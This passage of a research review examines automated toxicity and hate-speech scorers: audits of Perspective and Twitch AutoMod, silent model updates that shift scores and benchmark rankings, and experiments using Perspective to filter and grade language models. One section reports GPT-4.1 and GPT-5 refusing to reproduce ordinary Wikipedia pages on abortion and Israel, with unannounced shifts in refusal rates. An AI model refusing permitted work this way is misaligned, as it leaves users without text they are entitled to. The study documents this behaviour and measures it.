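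In HateCheck, Perspective wrongly flagged more than 80% of the counter-speech. The two results are compatible because HateCheck's cases are very short, and many repeat a hateful sentence almost in full. In the hate speech and misinformation data that Gligorić and colleagues used, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the statement it answered averaged only 3.4 words. The experts also had time to choose their words. Angry replies from ordinary users might well be flagged more often than the experts' replies, but neither test included any.

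According to the paper's title, scorers make these errors because they confuse using hateful words with mentioning them. Gligorić and colleagues tested this explanation on three OpenAI language models. Unlike Perspective, these models could be asked whether a text used or mentioned the words. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counter-speech in which it had mistaken mention for use, and 4.5% of the rest. The other two models followed the same pattern. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model could get both questions wrong on a difficult text.

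### A live test on Twitch

The services in the Hartmann audit return scores to anyone who sends them text, but on a live platform an outsider usually sees only whether a message appears. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) worked out how to test live moderation on Twitch, a live-streaming site where viewers post messages in a chat beside the video. Twitch's AutoMod tool holds suspicious messages for the streamer or a moderator to approve or reject. Because AutoMod is Twitch's own tool, the study isn't evidence about the errors of an outside scorer.

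The team set up closed channels so that no ordinary user would see the hateful messages. One bot posted over 107,000 comments from four datasets. A second bot recorded the messages a viewer would see, and a third received Twitch's notices about messages that AutoMod had held.

Some messages reached neither of the recording bots. The team posted a few of them by hand and found that Twitch had removed them before they reached AutoMod, apparently because they contained certain slurs. This earlier filter caught more than half of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender. A tester who relied only on AutoMod's notices would have missed it. Twitch also kept banning the bots, probably as suspected fraud, so the team had to create about 30 accounts.

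With every discrimination filter at its strictest setting, Twitch flagged 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones.

| Dataset | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC, counting only posts that every annotator found offensive as hateful | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, taken from Twitter | 6% | 3% |

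On DynaHate, the filters flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, which is no better than chance. Stricter settings caught only slightly more implicit hate. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the weakest active setting caught 5.3% of the hateful messages and the strictest caught 6.4%.

To check how much AutoMod relied on slurs, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive but slur-free posts that it had let through. They replaced each group's name with a slur for that group, and AutoMod blocked every post. Since nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the slurs caused the blocks.

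Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means to empower people or show affection. Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless educational or empowering sentences around them, such as a wish for all LGBTQ people to live freely. Twitch's AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at the middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, though the paper's abstract gives 89.5% as the maximum. AutoMod therefore often flags speech that the written policy allows, but the percentages are based on 20 hand-picked phrases and don't estimate the rate for educational speech in general.

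The team also tested whether AutoMod uses earlier messages as context. AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful posts with or without 100 harmless posts mixed in. But these were unrelated posts from a dataset, so AutoMod might still use context in a real conversation.

### One day of Twitter

All of these datasets were built to contain plenty of hate. For a more realistic test, *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew random samples from all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. The samples contained 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English, 240,000 in total. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral, and the majority label was used. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

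Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective's identity attack score, a range of open classifiers and two small language models. They measured performance by average precision, which is higher when hateful texts rank nearer the top. To calculate it, the texts are sorted from highest score to lowest. For each hateful text, the share of texts up to and including it that are hateful is computed, and average precision is the mean of those shares. If the only two hateful texts come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%.

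| Language | Research datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |

Part of the fall in Perspective's average precision, from 95.1% on HateCheck to 10.1% on the English tweets, would happen with any scorer. Ranking texts at random gives an average precision about equal to the share that is hateful, which is more than two-thirds for HateCheck and about 0.4% for the tweets. Perspective's result on the tweets is therefore about 25 times the chance level, while its HateCheck result is less impressive than it looks.

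When hate is rare, a low share of flags are correct. As calculated earlier, if 0.4% of posts were toxic and Perspective had the same error rates as on Civil Comments, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

Offensive tweets that weren't hateful also made the task harder, because they share swear words and insults with hate speech. They were 2.5 times as common as hateful tweets in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese, and made up almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. Other high-scoring tweets quoted someone else's hate speech, or were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the original tweet.

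Across the 12 samples, the best scorer tended to do better where existing research datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76. Its performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data. These findings could help explain the poor result in English, which has the most data but comparatively little about political hate. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 samples and one had only 31 hateful tweets.

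Perspective beat the open classifiers in every language except German, where it was half a percentage point behind. Researchers usually test these classifiers on more favourable datasets, so their weaknesses on real tweets are easy to overlook.

A scorer that makes poor decisions can still help moderators choose what to read. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that, even with the best scorer for each sample, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch over 80% of hate. In English alone, that is 5.1 million tweets a day. Reading 1% would catch between 20% and 40% of hate in most samples.

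A follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), expanded the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day. No threshold caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many that weren't hateful, and GPT-5.1, a newer language model, had the same problem. But about half of the hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2%.

The follow-up also accounted for how many people see a tweet, by simulating moderators who read tweets in order of a score that combined predicted hate with early engagement. With as many moderators as the platform had reported, they prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate. For English, preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The team concluded that the main shortage was of moderators, not technology. The estimate assumes that moderators reach a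 tweet soon after it appears, which would be hard to arrange in practice.

### Machine-written texts and disputed labels

The most striking figures on implicit hate come from ToxiGen, a dataset of sentences written by a language model. When Hartmann and colleagues coded errors by hand, they disagreed with or were unsure about ToxiGen's labels more often than HateXplain's. The Twitch team selected hateful and harmless sentences from ToxiGen partly by another classifier's scores, so the 7% figure partly measures how often two automated systems gave the same result.

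Perspective and AutoMod also miss many hateful posts written by people. Perspective missed 55% of the hateful posts in SBIC, compared with 75% in ToxiGen. AutoMod missed 94% of the hateful tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, almost the same share as in ToxiGen.

Labels for real posts can also be disputed. Of the texts Perspective had supposedly flagged wrongly, the coders judged 13% to be hateful and were unsure about another 11%. Of the hateful texts it had supposedly missed, they judged 11% not to be hateful and were unsure about another 12%. The coders were two researchers who could see which words had influenced the score, so their judgments aren't an independent standard either. But they suggest that the audit's error rates could be off by a fair amount in both directions.

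Hartmann and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using texts on which the annotators had agreed. This removes some bad labels, but it also removes borderline cases, which are presumably the hardest to score. In HateDay, annotators were more likely to have disagreed about the hateful tweets that the best scorers failed to rank in the top 1% than about other hateful tweets. A site whose users often post borderline comments should therefore expect more errors than the audit found.

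The definition of hate matters even when annotators agree. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as a tweet calling Germany's Greens vermin, and these made up 66% of the hate in German. The follow-up study used Twitter's own policy, which didn't list political affiliation as a protected characteristic. It found that an average of 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages were hateful, down from about 0.7% in HateDay. The tweets came from the same day, so the change of definition is the most likely reason for most of the drop. A scorer trained to detect attacks on race or religion would appear to miss much more hate under HateDay's definition than under Twitter's.

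A scorer can also have an advantage when the labelling guidelines share its developers' definition. On HateDay's Nigerian tweets, an open classifier reached an average precision of 30.9%, against 8.6% for Perspective. Tonneau and colleagues point out that HateDay's guidelines drew partly on the definition that the classifier's developers had used, so the classifier may have had the kind of advantage that Perspective had on Civil Comments. Local knowledge could also have helped, since the developers built the classifier specifically for Nigerian Twitter.

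## Scoring the same text again after the scorer changed

Error rates like those in the audits above can go out of date. The five-service audit describes the services as they were in 2024, and any of the companies could have replaced its model since. Perspective's users had no direct way of knowing when its model changed, because the service never returned a version number with its scores. A silent update is a change to a scorer's model that comes without a version number users can see or hold fixed.

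A researcher can detect an update to a scoring service by sending it the same texts on two dates and counting the decisions that changed. An ordinary classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so a different score suggests that the model has changed. Comparing accuracy on the two dates is a much weaker test, because corrections and new mistakes cancel out. If an update corrects a share c of the decisions and makes a share d wrong, then c + d of the decisions change but accuracy changes by only c − d. An update that corrects 5% of the decisions and introduces errors in another 5% changes one decision in ten but leaves accuracy the same.

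### Perspective in 2020 and 2023

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) compared old and new Perspective scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that developers give to a language model to see whether it continues them with something toxic. The dataset came with scores from 2020 or earlier. The team scored it again in February 2023 and counted any text above 0.5 as toxic.

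| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, though its counts give 46%. A site that kept its threshold at 0.75 would have flagged only about a fifth as many of the full sentences in 2023 as with the earlier scores.

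Some of this fall would have happened even if the new model's scores were no lower on average. The dataset's sentences were chosen by their old scores, with 25,000 from each quarter of the range, although high-scoring sentences are rare on the web. A group picked for its high scores will include many sentences that the old model overrated, and a different model will tend to score those lower. But Perspective also gave lower scores to text that language models had generated from the prompts. That text had not been selected by score, so the scores had probably fallen more generally too.

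The largest drops in individual scores look like corrections. A sentence about an Indonesian football club, whose name contains a sexual word in English, went from 0.87 to 0.01. A question about developing an "IoT product" (a device that connects to the internet) went from 0.78 to 0.02, and a statement that arthropods are invertebrates went from 0.84 to 0.11. The prompts that were no longer rated toxic also often contained "black" or "white", so the update may have reduced the scorer's earlier errors on identity terms. Among the largest rises were prompts with unusual compound swear words, one of which went from 0.11 to 0.89. These rises would fit the switch to the byte-reading model that Jigsaw described in 2022, but Pozzobon and colleagues don't identify the cause. They also didn't compare the changed decisions with human labels, so it isn't known how many of the 10,000 were corrections.

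Perspective's other attributes changed as well. The team measured each change with the Wasserstein distance, or how far scores would have to move on average to turn the old distribution into the new one. It was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threat. A site that chose severe toxicity to avoid flagging friendly swearing was therefore using one of the less stable scores.

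### How an update can invent progress

HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models on many tests, includes prompts from this dataset. Its maintainers add new models over time, and each model keeps the toxicity result from when they added it. By April 2023 the benchmark listed 37 models and was only about six months old. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 on the same date. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of a model's outputs that count as toxic. These are some of the results for toxic prompts:

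| Model | Published result | Rescored result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-curie-001 | 10.7% (35th) | 9.0% (23rd) |
| OpenAI's text-babbage-001 | 10.4% (32nd) | 9.5% (27th) |
| An Anthropic model | 9.3% (26th) | 9.5% (31st) |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | 10.1% (31st) | 10.1% (34th) |

Only 13 models' results changed, but 24 models changed rank, because a model can lose places when its neighbours' scores fall. In the last row, text-davinci-002 dropped three places with the same result as before. The lower half of the table was so crowded that 1.1 percentage points separated 23rd place from 34th. At the top, rescoring made little difference, so a developer looking for the least toxic model would have made much the same choice. (Models from Cohere, whose research lab ran the study, led both rankings.)

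Comparisons between research papers are more vulnerable to scorer changes, because authors often copy older methods' results instead of scoring the outputs again. UDDIA, a technique for making a language model's output less toxic, had a published result of 33.2% on the usual worst-case measure, which is the average across prompts of the highest score among 25 outputs. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later, the result was 23.6%. They found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the drop.

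If another team had invented a technique with outputs identical to UDDIA's, scored them in 2023, and compared the result with the published 33.2%, the new technique would have appeared to reduce toxicity by 29%. UDDIA's evaluation was open to the same problem because it took its results for other techniques from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to those techniques than it had at publication.

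Old labels on the prompts cause a further error. Researchers normally report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many score the outputs afresh but keep the prompt labels from 2020. Nearly half of the "toxic" prompts are then ones that the current scorer considers harmless. In an invented example, a model produces toxic text after 60% of the prompts that the scorer now calls toxic and after 20% of the rest. If the researcher keeps the old labels, the result for toxic prompts is

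(11,444 × 0.60 + 10,300 × 0.20) / 21,744 ≈ 41%

instead of 60%. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the prompt labels too, the measured toxicity of real models rose, especially for toxic prompts. The common practice had made the models look safer than they would have looked with one consistent scorer.

### When accuracy holds steady but the errors move

Checking whether an update made Perspective more accurate, and for whom, requires labelled data as well as the old and new scores. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) contains about 1.76 million predictions that commercial machine-learning services made on labelled data between 2020 and 2022. The services did tasks such as recognising speech, tagging images and judging whether reviews were positive. None of them scored toxicity, so the study is evidence about how companies update such services in general.

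The team tested 63 combinations of a service and a dataset, and performance changed in more than 60% of them. The service most similar to a toxicity scorer was Amazon's sentiment service, which is part of the same Comprehend product as the Amazon scorer in the five-service audit. On film reviews, about 10% of its decisions changed, while its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Since there were only two possible labels, updates corrected roughly 4.5% of the decisions and made roughly 5.5% wrong that had been right. Google's and Baidu's sentiment services kept exactly the same accuracy on all four datasets.

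Chen and colleagues also compared speakers with different accents. On a dataset of 30,000 spoken digits, the overall accuracy of Microsoft's speech service varied by only about 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the accents it recognised best and worst changed by more than three points. On a smaller dataset, Google's accuracy rose from 30% to 54% in a year, but its bias against non-native accents got worse. These cases are not typical, since the study found overall that gaps between groups tended to persist.

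An update could have the same effect on the website in the earlier example. Suppose the scorer at first wrongly flags 3% of all harmless comments, and an update then raises the rate to 12% for those that name a social group and lowers it to 2.5% for the others.

| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that name a group (500) | 15 | 60 |
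| Other comments (9,000) | 270 | 225 |
| Total | 285 | 285 |

The site's overall false positive rate is 3% on both dates, although people who write about these groups lose four times as many comments. An operator who watches only the overall rate has no reason to investigate.

A service's confidence can change separately from its accuracy. On the smaller speech dataset, the average confidence of Microsoft's service rose by about 32% in a year, while its accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. A pipeline that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would have sent fewer cases, even though the service was making slightly more mistakes.

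### Watching language models over a summer

Scoring text on two dates a year or more apart can't show when the scorer changed. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated their queries from July through September 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and fixed the version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results. Every week they sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Every two weeks they asked the language models GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page, and counted how often the models refused.

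The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, and its behaviour stayed constant between OpenAI's public updates. An outside scorer can therefore remain stable, though this result doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will keep it so. All the language models changed. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less than its predecessor, but it announced neither of these changes.

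Each percentage covers very few pages, so it sounds more dramatic than it is. The 20% for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Dai and colleagues note that a bill against abortion medication was passing through the Texas legislature that week, but acknowledge that any connection is speculation.

A language model can also answer the same request differently between runs, so a changed decision may be chance. To check, the team sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It explicitly refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. The repeats show that GPT-4.1 was reluctant to reproduce the two abortion pages by September, but the team can't tell how reluctant it was in July, when they ran each page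 only once per round.

Many refusals had little to do with the topic. The stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals was the length of the page. From 15 August, the team shortened such pages and tried again, so comparisons across that date partly reflect the change in method. Both dates in the Israel comparison, however, are after the change.

Cost limits this kind of monitoring. One round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and Dai and colleagues estimate that repeating the queries enough to measure random variation could multiply the cost by a hundred.

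### Why providers retrain

Jigsaw had good reasons to keep changing Perspective. People invent new slurs and coded terms, and Hartmann and colleagues agree that this warranted updates. Researchers also kept finding faults and expected Jigsaw to fix them, and websites moderating new comments usually want the best model available. If Jigsaw had frozen Perspective in 2017, it would still have the first model's strong bias against the word "gay", and a version frozen in 2020 would still score the football club at 0.87.

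Researchers comparing results over several years need the model to stay the same, so critics object mainly to unannounced updates. Jigsaw posted some changes to an online announcement group, but according to Pozzobon and colleagues, it said there that it couldn't notify users of every update and that scores might change without notice.

A version number would have helped. Wikimedia already returned one with every score from ORES, its service for spotting damaging edits to Wikipedia. In *New models coming to ORES* (2016), Wikimedia warned users of an upcoming retraining and gave an example in which the same edit's chance of being damaging went from 0.29 under version 0.1.1 to 0.18 under version 0.1.2. Anyone who had saved both responses could see from the version numbers why the scores differed.

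This only makes an update visible. To let users repeat an old measurement, a provider must also keep the old model running, which costs money and leaves its known faults in use. A provider could limit the harm by making the newest version the default and offering older ones only on request.

### What the 2026 archive preserves

Jigsaw never offered access to old versions of Perspective, and the last version will also become unavailable when the service closes on 31 December. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore archived Perspective's scores for 77 public datasets. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they submitted about 6.16 million texts and got scores for 5.9 million, or 95.7%. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive gives scores for all six production attributes for each text and the time of the query, which is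 the nearest available substitute for a version number.

The archive gives researchers a fixed baseline for testing Perspective's successors on the same texts. It also includes RealToxicityPrompts, so that dataset now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Hartmann and colleagues haven't yet analysed how the scores drifted.

The timestamps are only a partial substitute for version numbers. If Jigsaw updated the model in July, the archive mixes scores from two models, and the timestamps can separate them only if someone knows the date of the update. Texts that appear in more than one dataset might reveal the change if the team happened to score one copy before the update and another after it.

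The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, to protect privacy and respect the datasets' licences. Researchers must get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

The archive also can't show what score an earlier version would have given. Researchers could use the texts with both 2020 and 2026 scores to estimate the average shift, but the average wouldn't reliably predict the change for a single text, because some scores fell by more than 0.8 and others rose by almost as much. Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore old outputs before comparing new ones with them. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible from January. A published score for a text outside the archive will then be comparable only with other scores from the same version, and the researchers who published it usually can't identify that version.

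## Experiments in which a scorer filters and grades language models

Some developers have used Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to grade the model, so the same error can affect both steps. If the scorer gives a harmless text a high toxicity score, the developer drops it from the training data. The model then sees and produces less language of that kind. The scorer rates the model as safer, partly because the model now avoids harmless language that the scorer wrongly rates as toxic.

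As a rough estimate, if a developer trains on the comments from the earlier website example and drops everything the scorer flags, the filter removes 12% of the harmless comments that name a group and 3% of other harmless comments. Comments that name a group fall from 5.3% to 4.8% of the harmless text, which is probably too small a change to matter. A stricter filter would remove more.

A similar calculation shows the grading error. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts: 500 toxic ones, 1,000 harmless ones that name a group, and 8,500 other harmless ones. The same scorer flags 400 + 120 + 255 = 775. Now suppose the only effect of training on filtered data is that the model writes half as many harmless texts that name the group, and writes other harmless texts instead. The scorer then flags 400 + 60 + 270 = 730. Measured toxicity falls from 7.75% to 7.3%, although the model still writes 500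 toxic texts.

Researchers tested the steps of this chain mainly between 2020 and 2023. The models they used are now obsolete, but the experiments still show what filtering does.

### How RealToxicityPrompts was built and scored

Most of these experiments use *RealToxicityPrompts*, the set of sentence openings that Perspective scored so differently in 2020 and 2023. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective. They drew equal numbers from each quarter of the score range, cut each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. The first half, about 12 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), became the prompt.

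A model continues each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every continuation. Besides the worst-case average mentioned earlier, Gehman and colleagues report the share of prompts that lead to at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced at least one such continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. The researchers had also used Perspective scores to select the sentences and sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic.

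Counting a prompt if any of 25 continuations scores high magnifies a scorer's false positives. If the scorer wrongly flags a share f of harmless continuations, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never writes anything toxic will still fail on

1 − (1 − f)²⁵

of the prompts. That is 22% when f is 1% and 53% when f is 3%. Real mistakes cluster on certain prompts, which lowers these figures, but a result of 48% clearly doesn't mean that half of a model's output is toxic.

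In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) report that three of them compared Perspective with their own judgment on 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. They suggest that Perspective may do worse on machine-written text because it learned from online comments and because 20 tokens can be too little to judge. Stopping after a fixed number of tokens can also cut a harmless word short and leave a swear word.

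Gehman and colleagues also tried several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One of the most effective was further training on about 150,000 documents that Perspective had scored as non-toxic, which cut the failure rate from 88% to 59% on toxic prompts and from 48% to 23% on the others. Forbidding the model to use a list of bad words cut the rates only to 81% and 43%. These figures do not show how much of the improvement a human reader would have seen.

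### Human ratings of filtered models

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind asked human raters that question. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, after removing documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective. The last two columns show the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

| Threshold for removal | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
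|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

The filtering thresholds in these experiments are far below the 0.9 or 0.95 that Jigsaw suggested for training data. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, yet the strictest filter removed 78% of all C4 documents, so nearly everything it removed was harmless by Perspective's standard.

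For each model or combination of methods, the team picked 300 continuations, with high-scoring ones overrepresented, and later reweighted the results to correct for this. At least three raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The average human rating fell nearly in parallel with the average Perspective score, so the filtered models really were less toxic. The raters also found the text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before. Because they followed a slightly modified version of Jigsaw's instructions, their ratings check for the scorer's mistakes but don't test its definition of toxicity.

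Of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied. The gap widened as the team applied stronger measures to reduce toxicity. After the strongest measures, most of the high-scoring continuations were false alarms.

Some of this would happen with any scorer, because a larger share of flags are wrong when toxic text is rarer. But identity terms also contributed. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering hadn't stopped the model from using the word, and the word raised its toxicity scores. In this case the scorer's bias made the filtered model look more toxic than it was, the reverse of the loop described at the start.

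### What the filtered models lost

Researchers measure what a model has failed to learn by showing it real text and checking how well it predicts each next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter raised a language model's loss by 0.17 on documents with toxicity scores below 0.1 and by 0.9 on those with scores of 0.5 or more. The probability the model typically gave the right token therefore fell by about 16% and 59%, respectively. Overall, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%.

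Training on a random 22% of the documents might also have caused some of this damage, and the team could have measured how much by training a control model that way. They saw no signs that the smaller datasets were too small for the model, so a shortage of text is a less likely explanation.

Filtering also harmed predictions unevenly. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering worsened its predictions about women more. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering most worsened predictions of sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also worsened predictions of tweets in African American English more than tweets in White-aligned English. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting the African American English tweets (a loss of 5.53 against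 4.77), probably because the dialect makes up only about 0.07% of C4.

Welbl and colleagues then used tweets in both dialects as prompts. According to Perspective, the strictest model produced a toxic continuation at least once for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of the others. Human raters, who judged 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 (standard error 0.03) and 0.04 (standard error 0.04), which is no clear difference. The measures differ, since the first uses the worst of 25 continuations and the second is an average. Still, a developer who relied on Perspective alone would have reported a gap between dialects that the human ratings don't support.

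A small rise in loss can hide a severe bias, as Welbl and colleagues prove for filters that act on a model's output. Suppose a filter lets a text x through with probability a(x). The filtered model then produces x with probability p(x)a(x)/Z, where p(x) is the original probability and Z is the share of all outputs that pass. Since Z can't exceed 1, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

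−ln a(x) / n.

A filter that blocked 99% of all texts about female actors would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most ln(100)/100, or about 0.05, so anyone looking only at the loss could think the filter was harmless.

### African American English and identity terms

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic: further training on non-toxic comments, two methods that steer the model while it writes, and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. None removed text from the original training data. The toxicity labels came from people who had rated comments for Jigsaw, not from Perspective, so the experiment shows the effects of biased labels rather than those of an external scorer.

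The team measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. With one steering method, PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. The two sets contained different tweets, which weakens the comparison.

The dialect test was better controlled because each tweet in African American English had a counterpart with the same meaning. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English version as on its counterpart. With another method, GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting tested. GeDi's default setting was even stronger and made perplexity nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a much weaker setting.

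Crowdworkers then compared the four methods' output with plain GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect, and rated all four as less toxic. But the text got worse, especially after prompts in African American English, where the steered models tended to change the subject. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often after these prompts as after White-aligned ones. Further training was the only method they didn't rate as less fluent, which fits Welbl and colleagues' finding that filtering the training data left the text readable.

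Xu and colleagues blame biased labels like those that the earlier studies of dialect and identity terms found. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Some of the damage also came from training on comments and testing on tweets.

Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't produce reclaimed slurs, because it isn't a member of any group. That is a reasonable rule for what a model writes, but filtering the training data also affects how well the model understands what it reads, and people who write to it in African American English need it to understand them.

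### What different thresholds buy

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used thresholds closer to those that Jigsaw suggested. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. The table shows the effect of filtering C4 with Perspective. The two prompt columns give results on RealToxicityPrompts, where lower numbers mean less toxic output. The last column gives the average change in how well the models recognised toxic text after extra training for that task.

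| Threshold for removal | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | – |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 84.3 | 41.9 | −0.7% |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1 | 40.3 | −0.9% |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3 | 34.8 | −1.6% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2 | 30.0 | −1.8% |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 | −5.2% |

Filtering at a threshold of 0.95 did not reduce toxic output, and filtering at 0.9 reduced it only a little. A developer who wants a large reduction has to choose a lower threshold, at which the filter also removes a lot of harmless text.

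The labels for the recognition task don't come from Perspective, so its results avoid the circularity that affects the other columns. Most of the drop in scores at 0.3 was on DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest part fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen fell by less than a point. A model that has seen little abuse can apparently still learn to recognise obvious abuse, but has more trouble with less obvious abuse.

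Longpre and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, removing the 8% of documents that Perspective scored lowest. Recognition of toxicity improved by 1.4% and average performance on question-answering tasks by 1.7%, but toxic output rose by about 16%. The filter at 0.3 cut question-answering performance by 2.7%. Losing that much text may explain some of the drop, but the amount removed can't be the only factor, since a filter that removed 9% of C4 for low quality improved the same tasks by 2.5%.

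That quality filter increased toxic output. It favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books, and the books in the training data had more profanity and sexual content than most other sources. Developers who filter only for quality may therefore increase toxicity without meaning to.

A scorer has an advantage over a list of bad words because it can cut toxic output by a similar amount while removing less text. The list removed 21% of C4 and cut toxic output by 26%, whereas Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 removed 14% and cut toxic output by 24%. This comparison favours Perspective, because Perspective also graded the output. Longpre and colleagues trained each version once, so small differences may be noise. On a second dataset, the Pile, the result on toxic prompts was actually higher with a threshold of 0.7 (83.3) than with 0.9 (80.4).

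They recommend that developers prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity, and reduce its toxic output later through further training or steering. This advice depends on those later measures working, which the experiment didn't test.

### Circular evaluation

Longpre and colleagues' results on toxic output are an example of circular evaluation, in which a system is graded with the same scorer that labelled or filtered its training data. Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective for their training filter because it most closely matched the automatic test. Developers also used Perspective to grade their own models, as Google did in *GLaM* (2021).

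Hartmann and colleagues argue that using the same scorer to filter and grade a language model hides the scorer's errors in both steps, because a model that inherits the errors will do well on a test that contains them. They acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative. One of their examples is DExperts, a steering method that they say was trained on labels from Perspective.

The original paper contradicts this. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one model on toxic comments, the "anti-expert", and another on non-toxic comments, the "expert". The comments came from Jigsaw's 2019 competition and had human labels. A comment counted as toxic if at least half its annotators had marked it, and as non-toxic if none had. To write each token, the method combines the probabilities from GPT-2 (P), the expert (P⁺) and the anti-expert (P⁻):

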